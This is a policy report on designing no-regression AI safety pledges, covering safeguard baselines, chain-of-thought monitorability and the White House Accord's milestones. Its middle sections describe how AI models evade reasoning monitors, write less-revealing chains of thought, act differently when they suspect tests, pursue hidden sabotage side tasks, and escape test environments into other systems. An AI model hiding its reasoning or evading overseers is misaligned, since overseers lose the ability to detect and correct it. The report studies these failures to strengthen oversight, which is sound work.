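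Those cases are also worth reading. *RADE* proposes a drift statistic, the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes from one version to the next, such as from refusing to answering. In the example, it is 60 in 1,000, or 6%, three times the net decline. Some of these changes are improvements, so a high figure isn't a failure in itself, but it helps the monitor decide where to look. The statistic misses cases where both versions answer and the new answer is more dangerous.

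A poor test can also make two safeguards look alike. If almost any filter would catch the test cases, a weak new safeguard will pass a non-inferiority test. *Through the looking glass* explains why this is a particular danger for non-inferiority trials. An insensitive trial will probably fail to show that a new treatment is better, but finding no difference counts as success when the aim is to show that the treatment is no worse. The European Medicines Agency suggests including a placebo group where possible. A monitor could similarly run the test cases with the safeguard switched off to confirm that the test can detect a bad safeguard.

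Mixing the two groups causes a similar problem. If 10% of patients in a trial switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. The AI equivalent would be a system that sends some of the new model's test requests to the old model, so a monitor should check which model answered.

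### Choosing which model to compare with

Even a good test allows a small decline each time, so the choice of baseline affects how far performance can fall over several releases. A fixed baseline stays at the level of one past model. A rising baseline moves up whenever a new model does better and never moves down. Developers can also compare each model only with the one before it, which is convenient because they usually still run the previous model.

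Comparing each model only with its predecessor is the weakest of these rules. In the table below, the safeguard loses 2 points at each of five releases, and the margin is still 3 points. The verdicts assume 10,000 cases per model, which is enough to rule out a 3-point decline at every step.

| Release | Cases caught | Compared with the previous model | Compared with a fixed baseline of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
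| 1 | 93% | −2 points: passes | −2 points: passes |
| 2 | 91% | −2 points: passes | −4 points: fails |
| 3 | 89% | −2 points: passes | −6 points: fails |
| 4 | 87% | −2 points: passes | −8 points: fails |
| 5 | 85% | −2 points: passes | −10 points: fails |

By the fifth release, misses have tripled from 5 to 15 per 100, even though the developer has passed every comparison with the previous model. Comparison with the fixed baseline reveals the problem at the second release.

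Medical statisticians call this drift bio-creep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about testing each generation of coronary stents only against the last. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original comparison with a placebo. An AI pledge with a fixed baseline follows the same logic.

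*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated this drift in software that a manufacturer keeps updating. In one simulation, each proposed version was slightly worse on one measure of accuracy and improved by half as much on another, and the measure that declined alternated from version to version. Under a rule that compared each version only with the one in use, the manufacturer got nearly ten versions approved on average, counting the original, and the share of ill patients whom the software correctly identified fell from 79% to about 72%. Under a rule that compared each version with the original, this share stayed at about 78%.

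A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, since it does not protect later gains. If a safeguard goes from 95% to 98%, then to 96% and 94%, the last model passes because it is only 1 point below the fixed baseline. It also passes a comparison with the previous model. Only a rising baseline flags it, because it is 4 points below the best result. Feng and colleagues found the same weakness when the proposed versions of their software first improved and then alternately worsened and improved. Accuracy started at 70% on both measures and finished at about 75% under the fixed baseline, but at 80% under a rule that compared each version with every earlier approved one.

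If the baseline goes up whenever a model gets a higher score, one lucky result can set a standard that no model has really achieved. One of the rules that Feng and colleagues propose avoids this by raising the baseline only when a new version is demonstrably better than the existing one. They also adjust for the number of tests, because more tests make a false pass more likely. A model exactly at the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing any one non-inferiority test, but over 20 independent tests of such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

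A workable compromise is a fixed baseline that the monitor raises at set reviews. For the invented Company A, with placeholder numbers, the commitment might read:

> Company A will keep the model and safeguards it was using on 1 September 2026 available for testing. Before it releases a later model in scope, it will run both models on the same 5,000 new cases, supplied by the monitor. It will not release the new model unless the 95% interval for the change rules out an increase of more than 1 miss per 100 cases. Each January, the monitor will adopt a later model as the baseline if it has performed significantly better than the current baseline in two successive tests.

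### Precedents in trade and climate agreements

The Trade and Cooperation Agreement between the EU and the UK sets a fixed baseline for labour and environmental protections, which is their level at the end of the Brexit transition period on 31 December 2020. Neither side may weaken its protections below that level if doing so affects trade or investment between the two. Failing to enforce the law effectively counts as weakening it, so a government can't comply just by leaving its statutes unchanged. The labour baseline is the "overall" level of legal protection in each of several areas, such as health and safety, so a government has room to replace one rule with another of similar strength. The climate baseline is outdated. It uses the EU's old target of cutting emissions by 40% by 2030, but the target is now at least 55%, as the DDP Initiative notes, and the EU could in principle return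 to 40% without falling below the baseline. *Analysis of the Environment and Climate Provisions in the Brexit Deal* points out that the agreement's obligations in these areas are mainly about non-regression. If one side raises its standards and the other does not, a separate provision allows either to take proportionate measures, but only where a significant divergence has a material impact on trade or investment.

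Words like "affecting trade" can decide a case. The United States brought a labour complaint against Guatemala under CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic. The agreement barred Guatemala from failing to enforce its own labour laws "through a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction", and "in a manner affecting trade". The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel's *Final Report of the Panel* (2017) analysed each phrase separately. The panel found repeated failures of enforcement, as ILRF's *Labor Experts Censure “Wrong Turn” in CAFTA Arbitration Decision* emphasises, but it also required evidence that they had given employers a competitive advantage. It found such an advantage for only one garment manufacturer, and the United States lost. On labour inspections, the panel found too few proven failures to amount to a "course of action or inaction", according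 to its conclusions in IELP Blog's *The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report* (2017). The ruling came nine years after trade unions had filed their complaint, ILRF's *Wrong Turn for Workers’ Rights* reports. The panel reasonably argued from the text that the parties would have written the clause differently if they had meant it to cover every failure. Drafters of AI pledges should expect the same reading. If a developer promises no "sustained decline that materially affects public safety", the monitor has to prove that a decline happened, that it lasted, and that it materially affected public safety.

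Article 4 of the Paris climate agreement requires countries to "prepare, communicate and maintain successive" national contributions, as quoted in a brief on EU–Mexico trade by CISDL (2022), a centre for sustainable development law. Each new contribution is supposed to go beyond the country's current one, so the baseline rises with every round. But this progression rule applies to what countries promise, and their emissions can rise while their promises become more ambitious. CISDL notes that lawyers still dispute whether the contributions are binding. The DDP Initiative also sees a tendency in recent EU policy to weaken climate commitments that the EU had already agreed. An AI pledge that copied the rule would require each new safety framework to be stricter than the last, but it would not protect the safeguards themselves. It would also give developers a reason to start with a modest framework,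 since every later one would have to improve on it.

### Whether a floor discourages new safeguards

Developers can object that a floor makes them reluctant to try new safeguards. A company might want to add an expensive filter that could turn out to block too many harmless requests, but it may decide not to if it could never remove the filter. This reluctance would be strongest under a rising baseline that covers the safeguards in use, because every addition becomes permanent. A rising baseline for a measured rate also gives developers a reason not to run or publish tests that might show an improvement.

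The closest evidence, from simulations by Feng and colleagues, concerns a related problem. Stricter rules delayed good updates when every proposed version was a large improvement. Average accuracy over the whole period was about 79% if the manufacturer could release every version, 77% if each version had to pass a comparison with the one in use, and 75% if the comparison was with all earlier approved versions. The simulations don't show how a manufacturer would respond to the rules, so they leave open whether AI developers would hold back safeguards.

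Part of the objection disappears if the promise covers results and leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. The developer could then remove the expensive filter once it had a replacement that performed as well on the same test. A fixed baseline also helps because the developer can drop any safeguard it added after the baseline date, as long as performance does not fall below the baseline. But the public may then lose protection it has come to rely on.

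A pledge with a rising baseline could allow trials, in which a new safeguard would not raise the baseline for, say, six months. The company would need to tell the monitor that the safeguard was experimental before it saw the results, and it should not be able to renew the trial indefinitely, or every safeguard could remain an experiment.

Circumstances may also change so much that the baseline no longer makes sense. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could fully review it every couple of years, with automatic rules governing updates in between. For an AI pledge, the reviewers could lower the floor for a safeguard that had become unnecessary, provided the developer could show that removing it would not raise the remaining risk.

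## When the standard is hard to define: readable model reasoning

Some safety researchers want developers to promise that overseers' ability to follow a model's reasoning will not get worse, though this is much harder to measure than the number of harmful requests a filter catches. OpenAI says this ability did get worse with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026.

### Why written reasoning helps oversight

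Most advanced models work through a hard problem in text before they answer. This text is called their chain of thought. If a model is about to delete records it should keep, the plan may appear there first. Developers usually have a second AI model read the text and flag signs of misbehaviour. Researchers often call this second model a monitor, but this report calls it an "overseer model" to avoid confusion with the body that checks a pledge.

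Monitoring a model's written reasoning works because standard models can do only limited reasoning without writing. Each piece of text comes from one pass through the model's layers, so a model that needs more steps has to write down an intermediate result and continue from it. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability (2026) concludes that overseers are most likely to catch harms that require complex reasoning. A harmful act that takes little thought may leave no trace in the text. Korbak and colleagues describe the method as imperfect and recommend using it alongside others.

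Some architectures reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains one of them, recurrent depth, which OpenAI introduced with Astra. The model sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it uses some layers at least twice before it produces any text. A model that runs through 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory, which gives developers a commercial reason to build it. More extreme designs could let a model reason at length in internal numbers that people cannot read (latent reasoning), or let several models exchange such numbers directly.

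Training can also make the text less reliable, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write whatever earns the reward. OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning (training by reward), but it disclosed that it had accidentally graded them for several released models. It found no clear decline in reliability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The safety research group Redwood Research examined this evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

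### What developers agreed to, and what happened

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked frontier developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. They also asked developers to report on monitorability, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped found, recommended four norms that each leave developers a lot of discretion.

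| Norm | How the brief qualifies it |
|---|---|
| Develop and publish tests of monitorability, and report the results | Developers report "as appropriate", once standard tests exist |
| Avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" | "All else equal" |
| Prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning | "All else equal", and until interpretability methods (which study a model's internal workings) offer similar insight |
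| Treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures | Developers "might" give up a slight gain in capability to avoid much less legible reasoning |

The brief adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. It gives the reasonable example that rewarding good reasoning steps might make models safer, even though this means training on the chain of thought. But these qualifications would let a developer adopt all four norms, release a model that is much harder to oversee, and say that all else was not equal.

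Eight months later, OpenAI stated in its safety overview for Astra that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The chains were also shorter and often left out evidence that an overseer model needs, according to passages of the system card (OpenAI's published safety report on the model) that The Stack quotes. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If the other model completed 20% of such tasks, for example, Astra would complete about 68%.

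The cause of the decline is disputed. OpenAI said it was confident that architecture changes were not responsible. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper and then a researcher at OpenAI, also attributed the decline to models becoming more intelligent, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. According to *Understanding AI*, recurrent depth probably contributed as well. Pachocki responded to such concerns by saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

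The Astra system card contains something close to a no-regression commitment. Gizmodo quotes its statement that OpenAI "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", and notes that the card does not explain how that limit might be defined. The promise has an implied baseline, Astra itself, but no stated margin or test. According to an OpenAI summary that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Without knowing the limit, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise.

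Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Their joint letter argued that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability". This amounts to a no-regression commitment with a margin of zero. The researchers believe their work on this issue led to their dismissal. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that its decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

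### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, defines monitorability by how well an overseer can recognise specific features of what a model does, such as whether it will cause harm. Under this definition, monitorability depends on the overseer as well as the model, because a better overseer can identify more from the same text.

*Monitoring Monitorability* uses three kinds of test to measure monitorability. In an intervention test, researchers change the task, such as by adding a hint, and check whether the overseer model can tell that the change affected the answer. In a process test, the overseer must identify which of several methods the model used. In an outcome-property test, it must determine whether the result has some feature, such as code that cheats to pass a check. The suite has 13 evaluations across 24 environments, according to OpenAI's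 *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*.

The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the overseer model flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. If it flags 90 of 100 harmful cases and clears 80 of 100 harmless ones, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An overseer that flagged everything would score zero, because it would clear no harmless cases.

This score works well for research but can mislead in a pledge, because it treats missed harmful cases and false alarms alike. Suppose the overseer model catches 90% of harmful cases and clears 60% of harmless ones on the old model, but catches 60% and clears 90% on the new one. The score is 0.54 both times, although the share of harmful cases missed has risen from 10% to 40%. A pledge should therefore fix the false alarm rate and set its margin on the share of harmful cases missed.

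The paper also found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger model that reasons briefly, and overseers can follow it better. A developer whose new model fails a test may therefore be able to use a smaller model instead, without new training. This uses more computing power, which Inc. Russia notes could be a considerable expense for a company handling millions of requests.

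Drafters also have to decide what the overseer model may look at. UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), a primer by the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a broader definition that includes actions, outputs and other available evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) counts both reasoning and actions. A broad definition is closer to what the public needs, which is for someone to catch the misbehaviour by whatever means. But it allows the reasoning to become unreadable as long as something else makes up for it. For example:

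| | Caught from actions alone | Caught from actions and reasoning | Added by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| New model | 93% | 95% | 2 points |

The developer has lost nothing if its promise was about overall detection, but it has lost most of what it promised to protect if the promise was to keep reasoning readable. Reporting both columns would show which of these has happened.

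Giving an overseer model access to reasoning can even make detection worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a UK AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the overseer model, missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. The published account doesn't give the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It doesn't explain the effect either, but one possibility AISI raises is that models from the same family share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, a restriction that AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Whoever monitors a pledge should choose the overseer model, preferably one from another developer.

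The measure may also change between releases. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets, the code for the score, and a new filter that removes cases where noise dominates the result. Outsiders can now run many of the tests themselves, but a developer that adopts the new filter has to score the baseline model again.

### OpenAI's study of November 2026

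OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes of the decline using two measurable proxies for monitorability. The first is what a model can do without a chain of thought, because a model that can solve hard problems this way has less need to write its reasoning down. The second is controllability, or how far a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains. For example, in an earlier study described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, a model had to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning.

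The study examines four influences, covering models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia:

| Influence | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining (learning to predict large amounts of text) | Models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
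| Training on text that models have generated | Can increase controllability |

The measure for pretraining is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. The pretraining result is the most awkward for a no-regression commitment, because developers want pretraining to lower perplexity. A developer could keep its architecture, never grade a chain of thought, and still find that its next model needs to write out less of its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

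OpenAI said in September that architecture had not caused Astra's decline in monitorability. The architecture result complicates that statement but doesn't contradict it, since a change can improve a model's ability to reason without text and still be too small to explain the decline. But a monitor would want to see the evidence for each model before accepting that explanation.

Controllability has changed quickly. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI tested Astra on more than 13,000 tasks. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. An earlier OpenAI study found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when they knew about the monitoring. The Decoder reports 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking,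 but for chains of 10,000 characters, which are roughly twice as long or more. Because control decreases with length, the 0.3% cannot serve as a baseline for Astra's 60.9%, and a pledge that uses controllability has to specify the chain length at which it is measured.

The two studies also differ on reinforcement learning. In the earlier study, more training with a common form of it reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten, but the November study finds that such training can increase controllability. Both results may be right, since the models and training differ. But a pledge that relied on the earlier study to treat more reinforcement learning as harmless would soon have been out of date.

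OpenAI itself calls the two proxies imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitoring. High controllability is therefore a warning sign, but a rise in it doesn't prove that oversight has failed.

### How a proxy can hold steady while monitorability declines

A steady proxy doesn't prove that oversight still works. Suppose a developer promises to keep controllability, a measure of how well a model can disguise its written reasoning, below 5%. Its next model scores 2%, the same as the last one, but can now plan a harmful act without writing any of it down. The overseer model then reads an honest chain of thought that doesn't mention the plan.

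Depth of computation can be misleading in a similar way. Pachocki's factor of two is a modest increase over GPT-4, a 2023 model, yet without a chain of thought, Astra performs far better than its rivals. Depth limits how many consecutive steps a model can take before it writes, but better training lets it do more in each step, and a limit on depth alone would not account for that improvement.

Even a direct test of monitorability is only a proxy for monitorability in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Exame reports that in another OpenAI study, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions with its coding tool, Codex. If models behave differently when they suspect a test,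 the score can stay the same while monitorability in real use falls. But OpenAI also found that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

A decline in monitorability can also distort other safety results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaves less, or that overseers notice less of its misbehaviour. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that OpenAI relies on monitoring for key evidence that the model behaves well. The objection doesn't show that Astra behaves worse than it appears to, but a monitor should treat a fall in flags as an improvement only if results on monitorability tests have not declined.

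### A rule on outcomes or a rule on architecture

Safety researchers who want a commitment disagree about its form. Some favor an outcome rule, which would require developers to make their models sufficiently monitorable by any means they like. Others favor an architecture rule, which would bar developers from training models that can reason at length without readable text.

In one version of the outcome rule, a developer may use a model internally only if it passes a set of difficult sabotage tests. In each test, the model has an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and an overseer model tries to catch it doing the side task. The model passes if it cannot complete the side tasks undetected. The overseer can use any interpretability method that the developer uses in practice. The tests measure what the model can do, so testers have to make a serious effort to bring out its full ability.

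The best argument for this rule is that it covers the problem people are worried about, whatever the cause. A model fails if latent reasoning makes sabotage harder to catch, but passes if new interpretability methods let overseers read that reasoning, so nobody gives up a useful design for no benefit. People who disagree about whether written reasoning is worth preserving can therefore agree on the test. The rule also covers the effect of pretraining that OpenAI found, which a rule on architecture would not cover. Developers may also be more willing to abandon a design once they have evidence that it does harm.

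Supporters of an architecture rule reply that the evidence comes at a bad time, after the developer has paid for the training run and many of its staff have worked hard on a model they want to release. The developer can dispute whether the testers tried hard enough or whether the test resembles real use, and it can do so for every model. Undoing an architectural choice means training again, so the developer will be tempted to make a small repair and declare the problem solved. A developer can easily check a design against a rule before training.

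The evidence may also come too late. Suppose models with the old architecture gain 2 points per release on a test of reasoning without text, and models with a new architecture gain 5. After one release the difference is 3 points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. After four releases it is 12 points, but by then the company may have built its software, hardware and research plans around the new architecture.

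Another objection is that sabotage tests look only for behaviour that testers have thought of. A readable chain of thought can reveal problems nobody was looking for, and a model could pass every test even if its chain of thought no longer revealed such problems.

Astra gives each side some support. If OpenAI is right that architecture did not cause the decline, a company could have obeyed an architecture rule and still released a model that was substantially harder to monitor. But OpenAI measured the decline before release and released the model anyway, which is how supporters of an architecture rule expect companies to behave once a model exists. OpenAI cited other tests in which Astra was less likely to try to get around its cybersecurity restrictions.

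Repair after training may work better than those supporters expect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no overseer model, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. That is encouraging, but those models had known faults, and a monitor would still need to check a repaired frontier model on tests not used in the repair.

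A pledge can use both rules. An architecture rule reduces disputes after training, and an outcome rule catches declines in monitorability that have other causes. A weaker option is to promise only to publish monitorability test results, with an outside body confirming the methods and the unredacted data. A developer has less reason to distort a score that cannot block a release, and can also include experimental tests that are too unreliable to use as a release requirement.

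### Redwood Research's reporting proposal

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) develops this reporting option in detail. Under the proposal, companies would report how far their architectures allow latent reasoning or communication, share evidence about monitorability for outside experts to review, and publish a policy on the architectures that concern them.

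For the first, it suggests a measure from Google DeepMind called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the number of consecutive steps a model can compute before it must produce something readable. Companies would publish their method and apply it to models whose weights are public, so outsiders could check the calculation. They could then report their own models' depth as a multiple of a public model's. Pachocki's statement about GPT-4 resembles such a report, but without a published method or outside verification.

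The outside evaluator could interview employees instead of seeing the architecture, and employees would have a way to report false statements by the company. This protects trade secrets but relies on staff being willing to contradict their employer. Measuring depth also misses some forms of latent communication, because models can share parts of their internal memory without adding much depth. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to describe separately how their models communicate.

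An alternative measure could help settle disputes like the one over Astra. A company would estimate how much a new method raises capability overall and how much it raises capability without a chain of thought, then compare the two. Suppose past 10-point gains in overall capability came with 4-point gains without a chain of thought. If a new architecture brings 10 points overall and 9 without a chain of thought, general progress is unlikely to explain all of the 9-point gain.

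The reports would cover all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. This scope is broader than that of most pledges, and including prototypes matters because a company can drop a design more easily at that stage. Outside experts would see unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets redacted. Reviews would happen regularly, for example every six months, and possibly whenever a new method significantly increased depth.

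In its published policy, a company would explain which architectures could make monitoring harder, what evidence would convince it that a particular architecture does not, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also say roughly how much it invests in such architectures, for example as a share of its research computing power.

The proposal sets no minimum level of readability. A company could accurately report a steep, fully verified decline every six months and still comply. It could even state in its policy that it will always choose performance over readability. However, the proposal would provide most of the evidence that a no-regression commitment needs, including a verified baseline.

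### A draft clause

The following clause for the invented Company A combines the two kinds of rule with regular reporting. The numbers are placeholders.

> A model is in scope if it is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, whether or not Company A plans to release it. The reference model is the most capable model the company had in use on 1 August 2026. Before anyone uses a model in scope outside its test environment, the monitor will run it and the reference model on the same 2,000 new sabotage tests. An overseer model chosen by the monitor will read each model's reasoning and actions, at a setting that flags no more than 1 in 100 harmless tasks. Company A will not use the new model unless the 95% interval for the change rules out an increase of more than 3 undetected sabotages per 100 tests. Company A will not begin the main training run of a model with more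 than 1.5 times the opaque serial depth of the reference model unless the monitor has reviewed tests on a smaller prototype and agreed in writing. Company A will not deliberately reward or penalise a model for the content of its chain of thought. If it discovers that it has done so by accident, it will tell the monitor within ten business days and repeat the sabotage tests. Every six months, Company A will publish the sabotage test results with and without the chain of thought, along with each model's capability without written reasoning and its controllability at fixed lengths. An outside evaluator will confirm the figures.

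Paragraph 1 is a non-inferiority test, so an inconclusive result counts against the developer. The test counts undetected sabotages, so a more capable model could fail even if its reasoning was just as readable, because it succeeded at more of the side tasks. The developer would then have to improve its oversight along with its models. This is partly a limit on capability, and some developers will object to it for that reason. A drafter who wants to protect only readability could instead set the margin on how much reading the reasoning improves detection, but this would allow more harm to go unnoticed as models improve.

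Company A would breach the clause if it did any of the following:

- used a model internally before it passed, or after an inconclusive result
- began the main training run of a deeper model without the monitor's written agreement
- deliberately graded chains of thought, or reported an accident late
- missed a six-monthly report, or left out a model in scope

A rise in controllability would be a reason for the monitor to add tests, but it would not be a breach, because the link between controllability and successful evasion is too uncertain. A company could also train a model that fails paragraph 1 without breaching the commitment, provided it keeps the model in the test environment. An accident like OpenAI's would not be a breach if the company reported it on time and repeated the tests, since punishing honest reports would discourage them.

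The reference date may be the hardest part to negotiate. August 2026 is before OpenAI's release of Astra, which is so much harder to monitor than earlier models that it might well fail against that baseline. If the date were 1 December instead, the pledge would accept the decline that has already happened and only prevent further decline. OpenAI would have good reason to prefer the later date, because the earlier one could require it to withdraw or repair a model its customers already use. A compromise would be to keep the August baseline for new models and give the company a fixed period to bring existing ones up to it.

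## Agreeing dates and choosing a monitor

A no-regression commitment protects a level of safety that a developer has already reached. To get a developer to that level, a pledge needs a timetable and a monitor that will notice missed deadlines. The White House Accord gained its first dates in December 2026, and the only deadline in the Seoul commitments passed in February 2025, so drafters can learn from both.

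### What a milestone needs

A promise such as "an outside evaluator will assess our controls" describes a finished state, and a company can claim to be working towards it for years. A timetable divides the work into steps that the monitor can check one at a time. Each step needs a deliverable, a due date, an owner inside the company, evidence that the step is complete, and a stated response to delay. For the invented Company A, with placeholder dates, it might look like this:

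| Due | Deliverable | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A signed contract with an evaluator | General counsel | The contract, sent to the monitor with prices removed |
| 31 January 2027 | A written standard for each control | Chief safety officer | The dated text, sent to the monitor and the evaluator |
| 28 February 2027 | Working access for the evaluator | Head of security | Written confirmation from the evaluator |
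| 31 May 2027 | The evaluator's first report | Chief safety officer | The report, sent to the board committee and the monitor |
| 30 June 2027 | A decision on every finding | Chair of the board committee | A list of findings, each with a date for the repair |

The response to delay can be the same for every row:

> If Company A expects to miss a date, the owner will tell the monitor at least ten business days beforehand, give the reason and propose a new date. The monitor may grant one extension of up to 30 days for each milestone, and will publish the original date, the new date and the reason. If the deliverable has not arrived by the new date, the monitor will record the milestone as missed.

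The early dates warn the monitor of trouble. With only the May date, the monitor might not learn until then that the evaluator had never been able to log in. The evaluator confirms its own access because the company might count an account that opens nothing useful as access.

Work is sometimes delayed for good reasons, such as an evaluator pulling out, and the extension rule allows for that. Without such a rule, the company and the monitor will probably agree on delays in private, and outsiders will see only that a date has moved.

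Agreeing dates is difficult because the company knows how long the work takes and the monitor usually doesn't. The company also has a reason to ask for more time than it needs. When several companies sign the same pledge, the monitor can ask each of them separately to propose a date for the same task. If five ask for three months and the sixth asks for a year, the sixth would need to justify the extra time.

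A recurring milestone makes it harder for a company to undo the work once the date has passed. For example, if the company has to report the size and budget of its safety team every January, the monitor will at least learn whether the team has shrunk.

### What the White House Accord contains

Six companies signed the accord with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of "controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

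- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
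- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses the same controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that problems are fixed.

The wording on unintended access follows recent disclosures by AI developers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

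The National Law Review points out that banks and listed companies have long used a similar arrangement of management controls, internal checks, outside audit and board oversight. The September text lacked a timetable.

### The milestones of 3 December

Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), reported that the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on "official deadlines for four central goals" of the accord. The four goals match the four layers, but internal controls have two dates, so there are five deliverables. The White House described them in a statement after the meeting. The table uses the Reuters report of that statement, which The Standard and CNA carried.

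| Layer | Deliverable | Due | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | An announced process for implementing them | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" (Reuters) |
| Internal controls | Minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | "committed" (White House) |
| Internal team | A team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" (Reuters) |
| External auditor | An auditor hired to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" (Reuters) |
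| Board committee | A meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" (White House) |

As of 4 December 2026, none of these had fallen due.

The verbs in the Reuters report differ in strength. Reuters quotes the White House directly for "committed" and "will aim to", but "agreed" is outside the quotation marks, so it may be the reporter's summary of something firmer or weaker. For anyone who wants to hold a company to the December deliverables, the statement itself is a better source than a news report.

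The statement uses its strongest verb for its vaguest deliverable. Companies "committed" to minimum standards that nobody has defined, but they only "aim" to hold a board meeting, which is the easiest of the five deliverables to verify. Perhaps the executives who met the task force could not promise what independent directors would do. If so, each company could still have committed to asking its board for a meeting by a given date.

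Some press reports have made the deadlines sound more binding than they are. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) says the companies "must" meet "firm deadlines", although it also describes the accord as non-binding. It also lists roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, due by 31 December, which the Reuters report does not mention. A news summary in Head Topics' *White House Sets AI Safety Milestones for Tech Giants* calls the measures "not merely voluntary but mandated", which is wrong because the meeting put dates on a voluntary accord without changing its legal status.

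The December list has two of the five elements of a milestone, deliverables and dates. It lacks named owners within the companies, stated evidence and a stated response to delay, at least in the passages that Reuters reported. A company could say on 31 December that it had hired an auditor without naming the auditor or showing anyone the contract.

The list also leaves it unclear whether xAI or SpaceX made the promise. Musk signed for xAI in September, but the White House statement lists SpaceX among the companies at the December meeting and does not mention xAI. The monitor needs to know which company it was, because that company's board has to form a committee.

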